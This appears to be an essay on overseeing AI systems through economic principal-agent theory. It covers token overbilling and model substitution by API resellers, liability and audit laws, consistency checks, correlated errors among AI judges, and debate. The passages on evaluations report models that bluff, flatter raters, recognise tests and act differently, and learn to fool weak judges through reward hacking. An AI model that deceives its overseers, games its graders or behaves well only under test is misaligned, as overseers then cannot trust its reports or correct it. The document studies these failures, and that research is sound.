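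A visible goal solves the overseer's problem only if the AI system pursues it. Buyers in the experiment could trust the displayed goal because the researchers had given it to the model, and the model then mostly acted on it. An overseer can read the instructions her company gives an AI system, but training may have left the system with other aims, which she can't read in the same way.

Even when a model follows its goal, the goal may leave out something the buyer cares about, such as the price. Under liability, Claude's generous experts overcharged in 92% of the cases where they could. This was consistent with their instructions, because a false bill does not change the total that buyer and expert earn.

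### When the seller of the model is the expert

A company that sells access to a language model can cheat its customers even if the model is honest. Customers usually pay for each token, a short piece of text such as a word. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies charge for this reasoning but typically show customers only a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a request with 2,624 reasoning tokens. *CoIn* (2025) reports that hidden tokens often make up most of the bill.

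Such a company can cheat in the same ways as the mechanic. It can overcharge by reporting more tokens than the model produced, or overtreat by making the model write more than the customer needs. It can also run a cheaper model than the one she paid for, which overcharges her and, if the task is too hard for that model, also undertreats her.

Even visible tokens are hard to count, because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) estimates that a company could use this to inflate the count for one small model by as much as 11.2% without the report looking implausible. When the model's word choice was more restricted, the figure fell to 0.28%.

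Hidden tokens leave much more room for false bills. *CoIn* proposes that the company commit to a record of the hidden reasoning, so that an auditor can check its length and whether it fits the answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* instead uses the question and answer to estimate how long the reasoning should have been. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested these two audits and a third, and found that a dishonest company could pass all of them. In the worst case, it could overstate hidden tokens by 1,469% on average, turning an honest $100 bill into one of about $1,569. Under the third audit, it could add about 51% even when customers could read all the reasoning.

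These were experiments, so they do not show that any company bills this way. Hoque and colleagues blame the audits' reliance on evidence from the audited company. In the Indian pollution audits, independent engineers supplied evidence that the plants did not control. For AI services, Hoque and colleagues suggest that a third party could rerun the same request, or that secure hardware or cryptographic proofs could confirm what the model did.

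### Answers that are longer than necessary

An accurate count does not protect a customer if the company makes the model write too much. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of doing this on four openly available models. Each made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points overall. A customer would pay ten times as much for about the same number of correct answers.

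A long answer may be padded, or the question may need it, so Chen and colleagues send each question twice, the second time asking for a longer answer. An honest service should then write much more. A service that already pads its answers has less room to lengthen them, so the difference in length is smaller. With 20 questions, or 40 requests, the test caught an average of 85.1% of the services that padded, including some that padded only part of their answers. It wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of honest ones.

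The test flagged 7 of 15 real services. If all 15 had been honest and the test worked as well on them, it should usually have flagged none. But nobody outside the companies knows how they produced the answers. A company might have told its model to be thorough because it thought customers would like that, and the test would flag this too. Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed lengthening as inflation, whatever the motive.

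### Getting a different model

Undercover customers can test for substitution much as they test garages, by asking questions for which they know the real model's typical answers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers, which offer access to well-known models at lower prices or in countries where the official service is unavailable. They identified 17 resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models at each of three popular resellers.

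In 11 of these 24 cases, the answers were closer to a different model's than to the advertised model's. In three more, they resembled the advertised model's but differed substantially from those of its official version. Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on six services they set up themselves, half of them honest. The method wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the 11 cases.

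In four of the 11 mismatches, the answers pointed to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller is unlikely to do that to save money, so some mismatches may come from careless routing or errors in the test. Other cases look more like undertreatment. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B directly, it scored 3% in competition mathematics, compared with 14% for the real GPT-4o-mini, but 43% on difficult science questions, compared with 45%, so a customer who asked only science questions might never notice the substitution.

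Knowing which model answered also does not guarantee good answers. The official version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% of medical examination questions right, but the resellers' versions got about 37%, even though the identity test matched all three versions to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test therefore detected no substitution that could explain the worse answers, and Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A customer with medical questions would have learned more by testing the accuracy of the answers than by checking which model gave them.

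Substitution is harder to detect when a company does it only occasionally or uses a very similar model. *API-TAIL* (2026) examined services that sent one request in ten to another model. When the other model was the previous release of the advertised one, 200 test requests detected the substitution 33% of the time in one setting and 69% in another. With 400 requests, the rates rose to 62% and 93%. But in a setting with long answers, the test never detected it more than 7% of the time. Regular customers could pool their requests to pay for larger tests, but that would not have helped much in the setting with long answers.

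*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) discusses secure hardware as a way to prove which model a company runs, though companies would have to adopt it and it trades off security and performance. With such a proof, as with an itemised bill, customers could learn that the company had used a cheaper model, but not whether they needed the expensive one.

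## Pay, liability, reputation and licensing for AI systems that can be copied and reset

Buyers, employers and courts developed their remedies to control people, and those remedies rely on usually unstated facts about people. A mechanic, for example, can refuse a job, wants money, owns property a court could take, remembers his customers, expects to be in business next year and cannot be copied. An AI system may differ in all these respects.

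| A mechanic | An AI system | What changes for the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Can refuse the job | Starts work on whatever terms its user sets | She learns nothing from the terms it accepts |
| Wants money | Follows tendencies that training gave it | A bonus or a fine may have no effect |
| Owns assets | Owns nothing | Somebody else has to pay for any harm |
| Remembers past customers | May start each job with no memory of the last | She can repeat a test from the same starting point |
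| Expects future business | May end with the job, or when its developer replaces it | It has no future business to lose |
| Is one person | Runs as many instances with the same parameters | A fault in one instance is probably in all of them |

These are differences of degree, since some AI products keep notes from one job to the next, but each affects a remedy. For example, *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) mentions that a used-car seller can offer a warranty to show that his car is sound. This works because a seller who knew the car was bad would rather not offer one. An AI system that accepts any terms gives its user no such signal.

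Training is the closest thing an AI system has to pay. In one common form, the model answers many questions, a rater scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make highly scored answers more likely. As with pay-for-performance, the reward depends on something the rater can measure. But a bonus appeals to wants a person already has, and it works only while it is on offer. The garage mechanics stopped using their checklists as soon as the supervisor stopped collecting them. Training changes what the model tends to do, and those tendencies, good or bad, remain in every copy after the scoring ends.

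The person who uses an AI system has usually not trained it. The developer has already shaped its behavior, so the user is in a similar position to a patient whose doctor is paid by someone else.

### Whether the theory applies

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described a gradual failure in which AI systems become better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit, while people lose control over where society is heading. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that research on principals and agents does not support this fear.

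Suppose an agent's work is worth 100 to his principal, but she loses 10 of that because she can't fully observe him. If a more capable agent produces 200, Hanson would expect her to lose about 20, which leaves her with 180 instead of 90. She would be worse off only if the loss rose above 110. Hanson's list of what makes agents more troublesome includes hidden information, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate, but not intelligence. Economists' models typically assume agents who reason perfectly, and still predict modest losses. Hanson also doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse by choosing cleverer advisers.

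Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, answered that the models provide little evidence about this case either way. They searched widely and consulted specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. (One reader pointed out that they had not described their search, although much of their argument depends on how few papers it found.) They also warned that conclusions from one model often do not hold in another.

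Their most important objection is that in nearly all these models the principal knows every action the agent could take. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans and it develops a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A principal in a standard model would have known about the catalyst and could have ruled it out. She could also decline to hire an agent who would leave her worse off on average, just as the buyer in the standard credence goods model can stay away and keep 1.6. The losses in these models are therefore modest partly because of what the models assume.

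Hanson replied in the comments that he had only placed the burden of argument on people who think AI is radically different. He objected that critics can dismiss any theory by listing its assumptions, and that human principals are also often unaware of what their agents might do. Carlier and Davidson agree that new models could be useful, especially for estimating how much AI systems could gain at their principals' expense. They doubt that a model could show whether a designer has overlooked a dangerous action, because the modeller would have to assume the answer.

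Copying could raise or lower the losses. Carlier and Davidson note that copying an AI system is easier than training another worker, so competition might leave each system with less to gain. But Hanson's list also includes coordination, and instances of the same model may coordinate more easily than strangers do.

Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too* objects that Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals that can stop agents from abusing their power. Carlier and Davidson thought people would stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce contracts with them, though one reader doubted that people would notice in time. Another reader argued that the "contract" with an AI system is the set of goals its designers give it, so no court has to enforce it. But those goals can have gaps, as contracts do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell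 and Hadfield, 2018) compares them to incomplete contracts, such as a contract for peas that leaves out what happens if the peas are rotten.

More recent papers mostly accept that AI systems have information their users lack, but disagree about whether the two have conflicting aims. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that an AI system has no values of its own, and that conflict arises because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly and because developers, users and other people affected want different things. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models seemed to pursue aims that nobody had given them, and conclude that the theory fits. Kolt (2025) thinks in *Governing AI Agents* that the problem is often incompetence instead. For example, a customer-service system that misstates a company's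 policy in an unfamiliar case may have no motive for doing so.

All three may be right about different failures, and an overseer would need a different remedy for each. A developer can rewrite a bad objective once someone notices it, but must discover an aim that training produced by accident before trying to correct it. Better incentives will not help a system that can't do the job. The theory is therefore more useful for working out what an overseer has to observe than for predicting how much she could lose.

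### Rewarding what a rater can see

Rauba and colleagues illustrate pay-for-performance with a gold mine. The owner can't see whether the miner works hard, but hard work raises the chance of a rich find from one in three to two in three. If she pays him $100 for a rich find and nothing otherwise, he works hard, and her expected profit rises from $1,000 to about $1,433. This works because the miner wants the $100. Kolt doubts that an AI system wants money. A developer might be able to build in that desire, but the system would have a reason to put its own interests before the user's. The bonus is supposed to solve that same conflict.

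Training avoids this difficulty but brings back the problem of rewarding what the principal can measure. Suppose a rater gives an answer 10 points if it looks right, 0 if she spots an error, and 4 if the model admits that it doesn't know. She recognises every right answer but catches only one wrong answer in five. If the model would be right 30% of the time on hard questions, guessing scores 8.6 points on average, so training will teach it to bluff. Admitting ignorance would score more only if she caught at least 86% of the errors.

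She could instead deduct points for the errors she catches. A mechanic can escape a large fine by going bankrupt, but the developer can make a deduction as large as it likes. Here, 33 points would be enough to remove any gain from bluffing. But errors she can't catch still earn 10 points, so training may also favour more convincing errors. If she then caught only one error in ten, the deduction would have to be 76 points.

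Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, list several habits that AI systems can acquire in training and that make them harder to supervise. One is sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer an evaluator would prefer instead of a better one. Prendergast's engineer did the same when his bonus depended on it. A user can hide her opinion from an AI system, as a manager can from an engineer, but this will not remove a bias the system acquired from thousands of earlier ratings.

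A developer's equivalent of Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed salary would be not to score tasks that a rater can't judge. But the developer would then have to rely on whatever habits the model already has.

### Who pays when an AI system does harm

A fine cannot deter a system that owns nothing, so the law has to hold someone else responsible. One possibility Gabison and Xian describe under American law is that courts treat an AI system as a product. Anyone it harms could then sue any company in the supply chain over a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings. Liability is usually strict, so the company pays even if it was careful.

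Software has features of both a product and a service, and Gabison and Xian think AI systems move closer to services as they become more autonomous. If courts treat the system's work as a service, they ask whether someone failed to take reasonable care. A firm that used the system could be liable for choosing it carelessly or supervising it badly. It could also be liable as an employer is for an employee's acts at work, even if the firm did nothing wrong. When an AI system passes part of a job to another system, Gabison and Xian expect courts to treat this as a question of supervision.

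One principle is to hold liable whichever party, the developer or the user, can prevent the harm at the lower cost. Suppose 10,000 accounting firms use the same model, and a fault in it costs each firm's clients $1,000 a year. The developer could fix the fault for $1 million, or $100 per firm, while a firm could catch the errors only by redoing the work for $2,000. If the firms are liable, each will pay the $1,000, and the fault will remain unless they can persuade the developer to fix it. If the developer is liable, it has a strong reason to fix the fault. But suppose the errors come from firms uploading the wrong year's records, which each firm could avoid for $20. Making the developer pay would then remove the firms' reason to be careful.

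Users who can't judge an AI system's work can seldom prevent its mistakes more cheaply than the developer can, which is a reason to hold the developer liable. Developers object that they can't foresee how customers will use their systems. Gabison and Xian suggest that developers and customers divide the risk by contract, after legislators and courts have made clear who is liable if they don't.

Copying also makes the losses harder to insure. If an accountant's mistake costs 50 clients $2,000 each, the total is $100,000, and other accountants will probably not make the same mistake that year. If a model used by five million people makes that mistake for all of them, the total is $10 billion, and all the claims arrive together. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) counts an AI developer as large if its yearly revenue is above $500 million. It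 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A developer just above the revenue threshold could not pay for $1 billion in damage with a full year's revenue. The Act imposes civil penalties but gives injured people no new right to sue, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

For some work, an AI system can provide a proof that a computer can check, which is better than a promise of compensation. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a small program can check every step. A mathematician who uses it doesn't have to understand the proof or trust its author, whether that is a person or an AI system.

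A proof checker rejects faulty work before anyone relies on it, whereas an ordinary guarantee punishes the expert only after a failure. In this respect the checker is like the software that enforced liability in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment. Machine-checked proof is therefore a promising remedy where people can use it.

But somebody has to check that the proof covers the right property. Suppose a company wants a program that never reveals a password and asks for a proof that the program never displays it on the screen. The proof can be valid even if the program sends the password by email. A proof also doesn't rule out that the program is longer or more expensive than necessary. For most advice, including whether a patient needs an operation, nobody knows how to write a statement that a machine could prove.

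### One record for every copy

Copying makes reputation more informative about rare faults, because each job is evidence about every instance of the model. Suppose a certain kind of bad work occurs in one job in 10,000. A mechanic who does 500 jobs a year has about a 5% chance of producing an example in a year, while a model that does a million jobs will produce about 100. Even if customers recognise only one example in fifty, they will find about two. But more jobs will not help if customers can never recognise the fault, as when a car runs well after a needless repair.

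Resetting allows better audits. Researchers testing how Austrian computer shops treated insured customers had to compare different shops, because a shop would have remembered the same customer bringing in the same fault twice. An overseer can give an AI system a job, reset it, and repeat the job with only the sentence about who is paying changed. She should run each version many times, because a model's behaviour can vary even when the request is identical, as Gabison and Xian note. The main danger is that the system may behave differently when it detects a test.

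Reputation is less useful as an incentive for the system itself. In the earlier example, a mechanic treated a customer properly only if he expected at least five more visits. An instance that ends with the job has no later visits to lose, so its honesty depends on the habits training gave it. The developer does have future business to lose, which could be a powerful incentive because one bad habit can drive away customers everywhere. But this works only if customers can discover the habit and connect it with the developer.

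The Illinois law will provide less of this information than it could. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours of learning of them. These include cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. But the reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the state's yearly summary, due from 2029, will be anonymised and will combine information from different incidents. Secrecy may encourage companies to report more fully, but customers will not be able to tell from the summary which companies had the incidents.

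A model's track record becomes a weaker guide when the model is updated. If a model completes 3,000 carefully checked jobs without a serious error, a customer can be 95% confident that its rate of serious errors is below about one in 1,000. After an update, that figure describes the old version. A small update may leave most of the model's behavior unchanged, but the customer can't tell how much of the old record still applies, and she may not know about the update.

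The developer can rebuild part of the record by giving the new version the same 3,000 jobs, perhaps within hours. A hospital could not ask a new surgeon to repeat her predecessor's operations. Repeating the jobs works only where the right answers are known, and the results can mislead if those answers are in the new version's training data.

The Illinois Act requires a developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. Large developers' reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved. But each large developer chooses its own test for whether a modification is substantial, and only has to describe that test. A company that wanted to preserve a good record could therefore set a high threshold and make many changes below it.

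### Tests, auditors and their fees

A licensing board has to examine each surgeon separately, but one examination can cover every copy of an AI model. The model's licence would need renewing after each substantial change, though, whereas a surgeon's can last her whole career. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposes something close to a licence in an essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block or reverse a release.

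No American state has gone that far, but Illinois has come closest. Its legislature passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. From January 2027, when the law takes effect, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they may develop, deploy or operate their most powerful models in the state. They don't have to pass a test, so this is registration. From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, this is the first time any American government has required an outside check of an AI company's safety claims.

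The auditor mainly checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, including following its own safety plan. Like an itemised bill, the audit can show that a company did what it said, but not that this was enough. A company with a modest plan could pass more easily than one with an ambitious plan, so companies might promise less. However, the law requires every plan to cover certain subjects, such as the security of unreleased models and the risks of using them inside the company.

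The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that neither can have a financial interest in the other and that payment can't depend on the audit's results. But the auditor may still hope to be hired again. Suppose an audit brings in a profit of $1 million, and a severe report reduces the auditor's chance of getting next year's contract from 90% to 50%. A severe report then costs the auditor $400,000 in expected profit, even though the current fee is unaffected. The auditors in Gujarat faced the same temptation, although the rules there limited how long a firm could audit the same company. The Illinois audit rules have no such limit.

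California has started with the auditors instead. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for assessing AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. According to CalMatters, the June version of AB 1405 barred auditors from seeking a job with a company they were auditing, and from taking audits where a financial or other interest could be expected to impair their objectivity.

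Under the version of SB 813 that the Assembly committee analysed in July, a new commission would write one standard for compliance with state law and a stricter one for systems that go well beyond it. The stricter standard resembles a certificate, because a system could be sold without meeting it. Only two of the commission's seven seats would go to businesses that develop or deploy AI, which partly addresses Leland's worry about professions that set their own standards. The commission would also write procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresent their findings.

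When the committee wrote its analysis, California did not yet require any AI company to have an independent audit. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step towards such requirements. Suspension gives auditors something to lose, but, as in Gujarat, this will deter them only if someone checks their findings.

Anthropic's own proposal, which the committee also describes, relies more on publicity. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted version of a company's latest risk report, have access to its most capable models, and publish a review that includes any disagreements. Except for confidential information, the evaluator could generally publish anything, including concerns about how the company behaved during the review. But because the company would still hire the evaluator, the evaluator would have some reason to stay on good terms with it.

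In Gujarat, a plant's smoke could change before engineers re-checked an auditor's readings. A regulator who kept a copy of a tested AI model could repeat an auditor's tests on the same system months later. The Illinois audit rules don't provide for keeping a copy, although doing so would probably cost little compared with the audit.

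## Using AI systems to check and compete with one another

An overseer who can't judge an AI system's work can still test the system by asking it the same question again with one detail changed, having a second system check the answer, or having two systems argue against each other.

### Asking the same question twice

Matched tests with people are slow and small. A Swiss study compared dentists who had heard about a second opinion with dentists who hadn't. It had about 90 visits in each group, so the estimated difference was uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. An overseer can reset an AI system after each answer and ask it each version of a question 1,000 times, which reduces the uncertainty to about 4 points. But all those runs concern a single case, so she also needs many different cases.

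Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for rules that correct answers must obey even when nobody knows the correct answers. They found that a chess engine gave opposing valuations to equivalent positions. OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted that sports records would improve and then get worse, although a record can't get worse. An AI judge assigned bail to a defendant only after the researchers had added a felony to his criminal record. Someone without legal training can see that this is a mistake, because a longer record shouldn't help him.

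An inconsistency proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. The frequency of inconsistencies also gives the overseer a minimum error rate. Suppose a system has to choose between a gasket and a cooler, and contradicts itself on 20% of pairs of equivalent cases. Each contradiction contains one error, so at least 10% of its answers are wrong. The true rate could be much higher, because a system can give the same wrong answer to both cases in a pair. For example, a system that recommends a new cooler for every car never contradicts itself, even if most of the cars need only a gasket.

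She also needs to know how often the system gives different answers to the same request. If it is right 90% of the time and its errors are random, two identical requests will get different answers 18% of the time. One pair of conflicting answers therefore doesn't show that the changed detail mattered.

### Models that recognise a test

Undercover customers try to pass as ordinary ones, but tests of AI systems often look different from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which came from tests. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three large companies did better than its predecessors.

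Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or behave differently as a result. There is some evidence on both. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of some test runs. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites about 9% for the later Claude Opus 4.7 in a different test. These figures count only cases where the model mentioned its suspicion, so the true rates may be higher.

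Other researchers changed the signals inside models associated with recognising a test, and the models' behaviour on safety tests changed too. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to act covertly. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that the models acted covertly less often afterwards but had also become more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred only because the models recognised that they were being tested.

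Matched tests are especially unreliable when a system can tell it is being tested. If it pads its work only when it thinks an insurer is really paying, and it recognises both versions of the question as tests, it will treat them alike and appear honest. Bad behaviour in a test is usually stronger evidence than good behaviour, but Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in a test because it has worked out that its actions there have no consequences.

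An overseer can make tests harder for a model to recognise by using real requests from the past. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed removing the last answer from a real conversation and having the model write a new one. The earlier answers can still affect how real the conversation looks to the model. Li and colleagues found that every model they asked judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use, even after the researchers replaced the last nine messages.

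### When two advisers make the same mistakes

A second AI opinion costs little, but its value depends on whether the two advisers go wrong on different questions. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9.

The table assumes that each question has only two possible answers, so advisers who are both wrong always agree.

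| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

An independent second adviser exposes nine of every ten errors the first one makes, but if the two advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second exposes fewer than four. The overseer could easily miss this drop, because correlated advisers also disagree less often, and a pair that seldom disagrees looks reliable.

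*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much real models' mistakes overlap. It compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten possible answers, the figures were 42% and 13%.

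These percentages leave out how often both models are wrong in the first place, so they are not correlations like those in the table. Random picking is also a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and because two models that are both right will count as making the same error if the answer key is wrong. A third test comes closer to a correlation. Twenty models rated how well applicants' résumés matched job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the gaps between their ratings and a human's had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure may be too high, since an odd rating by the human would count as an error by both models.

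Buying models from different companies only partly reduces shared errors. In the larger set, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same basic design about 8 points more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

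*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency among 130 models. Its measure subtracts the overlap that two independent models would have by chance, given their accuracy. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and mostly multiple-choice questions, so the overlap between current models on open-ended work may differ.

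Adding more advisers doesn't correct mistakes they all share. If every available model gets the same 5% of questions wrong, a hundred models can agree on those questions and still be wrong. It would be more useful to test the candidates on questions with known answers and choose two that rarely make the same mistakes, since different brand names aren't enough to show that their mistakes differ.

### A checker with nothing to sell

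A second model that only checks the work gains nothing by approving it, like an adviser who doesn't sell repairs. But it may still be unable to recognize a mistake. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The markers accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves, so they overrated weaker models, and some were especially lenient toward models from their own company. They also underrated more accurate models, because they rejected correct answers whenever they were mistaken themselves. An older model used to check a better new one would therefore accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones.

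Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of those from a larger model in the Llama family, although the Llama model answered more of the same questions correctly in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%).

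Models also seem to prefer their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked them. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced this preference by about 8%, so hiding the names is no remedy. Earlier work reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) suggests that the preference extends to other models from the same family.

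A judge may prefer its own answer because it is better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's choice with trusted judgements of each answer's quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that a judge that can't solve a hard problem will accept many wrong answers, whichever model wrote them. For example, if a judge accepts 60% of its own wrong answers and 50% of the wrong answers from an equally capable model, only the 10-point difference is self-preference. The other 50 points come from the judge's inability to solve the problems, which a judge from another company might share.

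Nobody has fully explained the preference. One theory is that judges favour familiar text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing answers that were about equally familiar to the judge. Among the most familiar answers, judges still showed a clear preference in programming, but almost none in health questions. The judges followed detailed marking criteria, so using such criteria doesn't remove the preference.

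### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than people. As in any tournament, the judge only has to compare the contestants. Two copies of the same model are evenly matched, which should make both work hard to win.

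Debate depends on true answers being easier to defend than false ones, because an opponent can point out the flaws in a false answer. If evenly matched debaters could defend both equally well, the judge would pick the right side only half of the time, however brilliant their arguments were.

Experiments usually compare debate with a single adviser, who argues for one answer and is right half of the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first experiments, in which short debates about a text did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, judges who could not read the text were more accurate with debates than with single advisers. This advantage may have come from the quotations the debaters supplied, and results were mixed when the judge could see everything. Research cited in *Confirmation bias*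 (2025) found that judges agreed more often with single advisers who were more capable, and so were wrong more often.

More recent experiments with human judges favour debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after hearing a single adviser. Carro and colleagues asked 507 people about unfamiliar technologies, selecting participants so that about half began with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser.

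The second result is less impressive than it looks. People who started at 41% could have reached 50% by tossing a coin, a rise equal to more than half of the gain. The group with the single adviser started at 51%, so tossing a coin would not have raised its score. With roughly a hundred people per condition, the 9-point difference between the final scores could also be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges that were less capable than the debaters:

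| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. The larger AI judges also knew most of the answers in advance, so their results are weak evidence about judges who depend on the debaters. Gemma, a small model, did much worse after reading a debate than before.

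Several judges can do better than one if they vote separately. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate first brought no further gain. When three copies of one AI model had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of copies, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. Panels of seven judges drawn from five models improved from 58% to 64% through discussion, as one would expect if the models had different blind spots.

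### When the judge rewards persuasion

The results vary so much partly because judges use the arguments differently. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming problems or visual puzzles and a second criticise the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In three of five combinations of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a scale that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the gain came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions.

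The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its criticism. In the other two combinations, judges took the critic's word and did much less checking of their own once they had its criticism. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but an overseer could test both conditions in advance on problems with known answers. She might also be able to skip a full debate, because nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement and further rounds made no measurable difference.

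An unwary judge can be swayed by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about four detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a strong first impression. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. The rewriting moved their verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. If judges would otherwise be right 60% of the time, a shift of that size towards the wrong side would leave them right about 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

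Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric would probably have less effect. But training selects in a similar way, because a system rewarded for winning debates will learn whatever tricks work on the judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model both to solve hard mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, which didn't change during the training, acted as judge and voted eight times on whether each solution was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes that the solution was right, and the critic's was the share that it was wrong. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers then limited objections to 150 words.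 This worked, but the limit may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error.

With the limit in place, debate kept the solver from learning to fool the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained the solver without a critic, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge approved, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked slightly higher (74.7%, compared with 72.6%) and stayed there. With an answer key instead of a judge, accuracy reached 77.3%.

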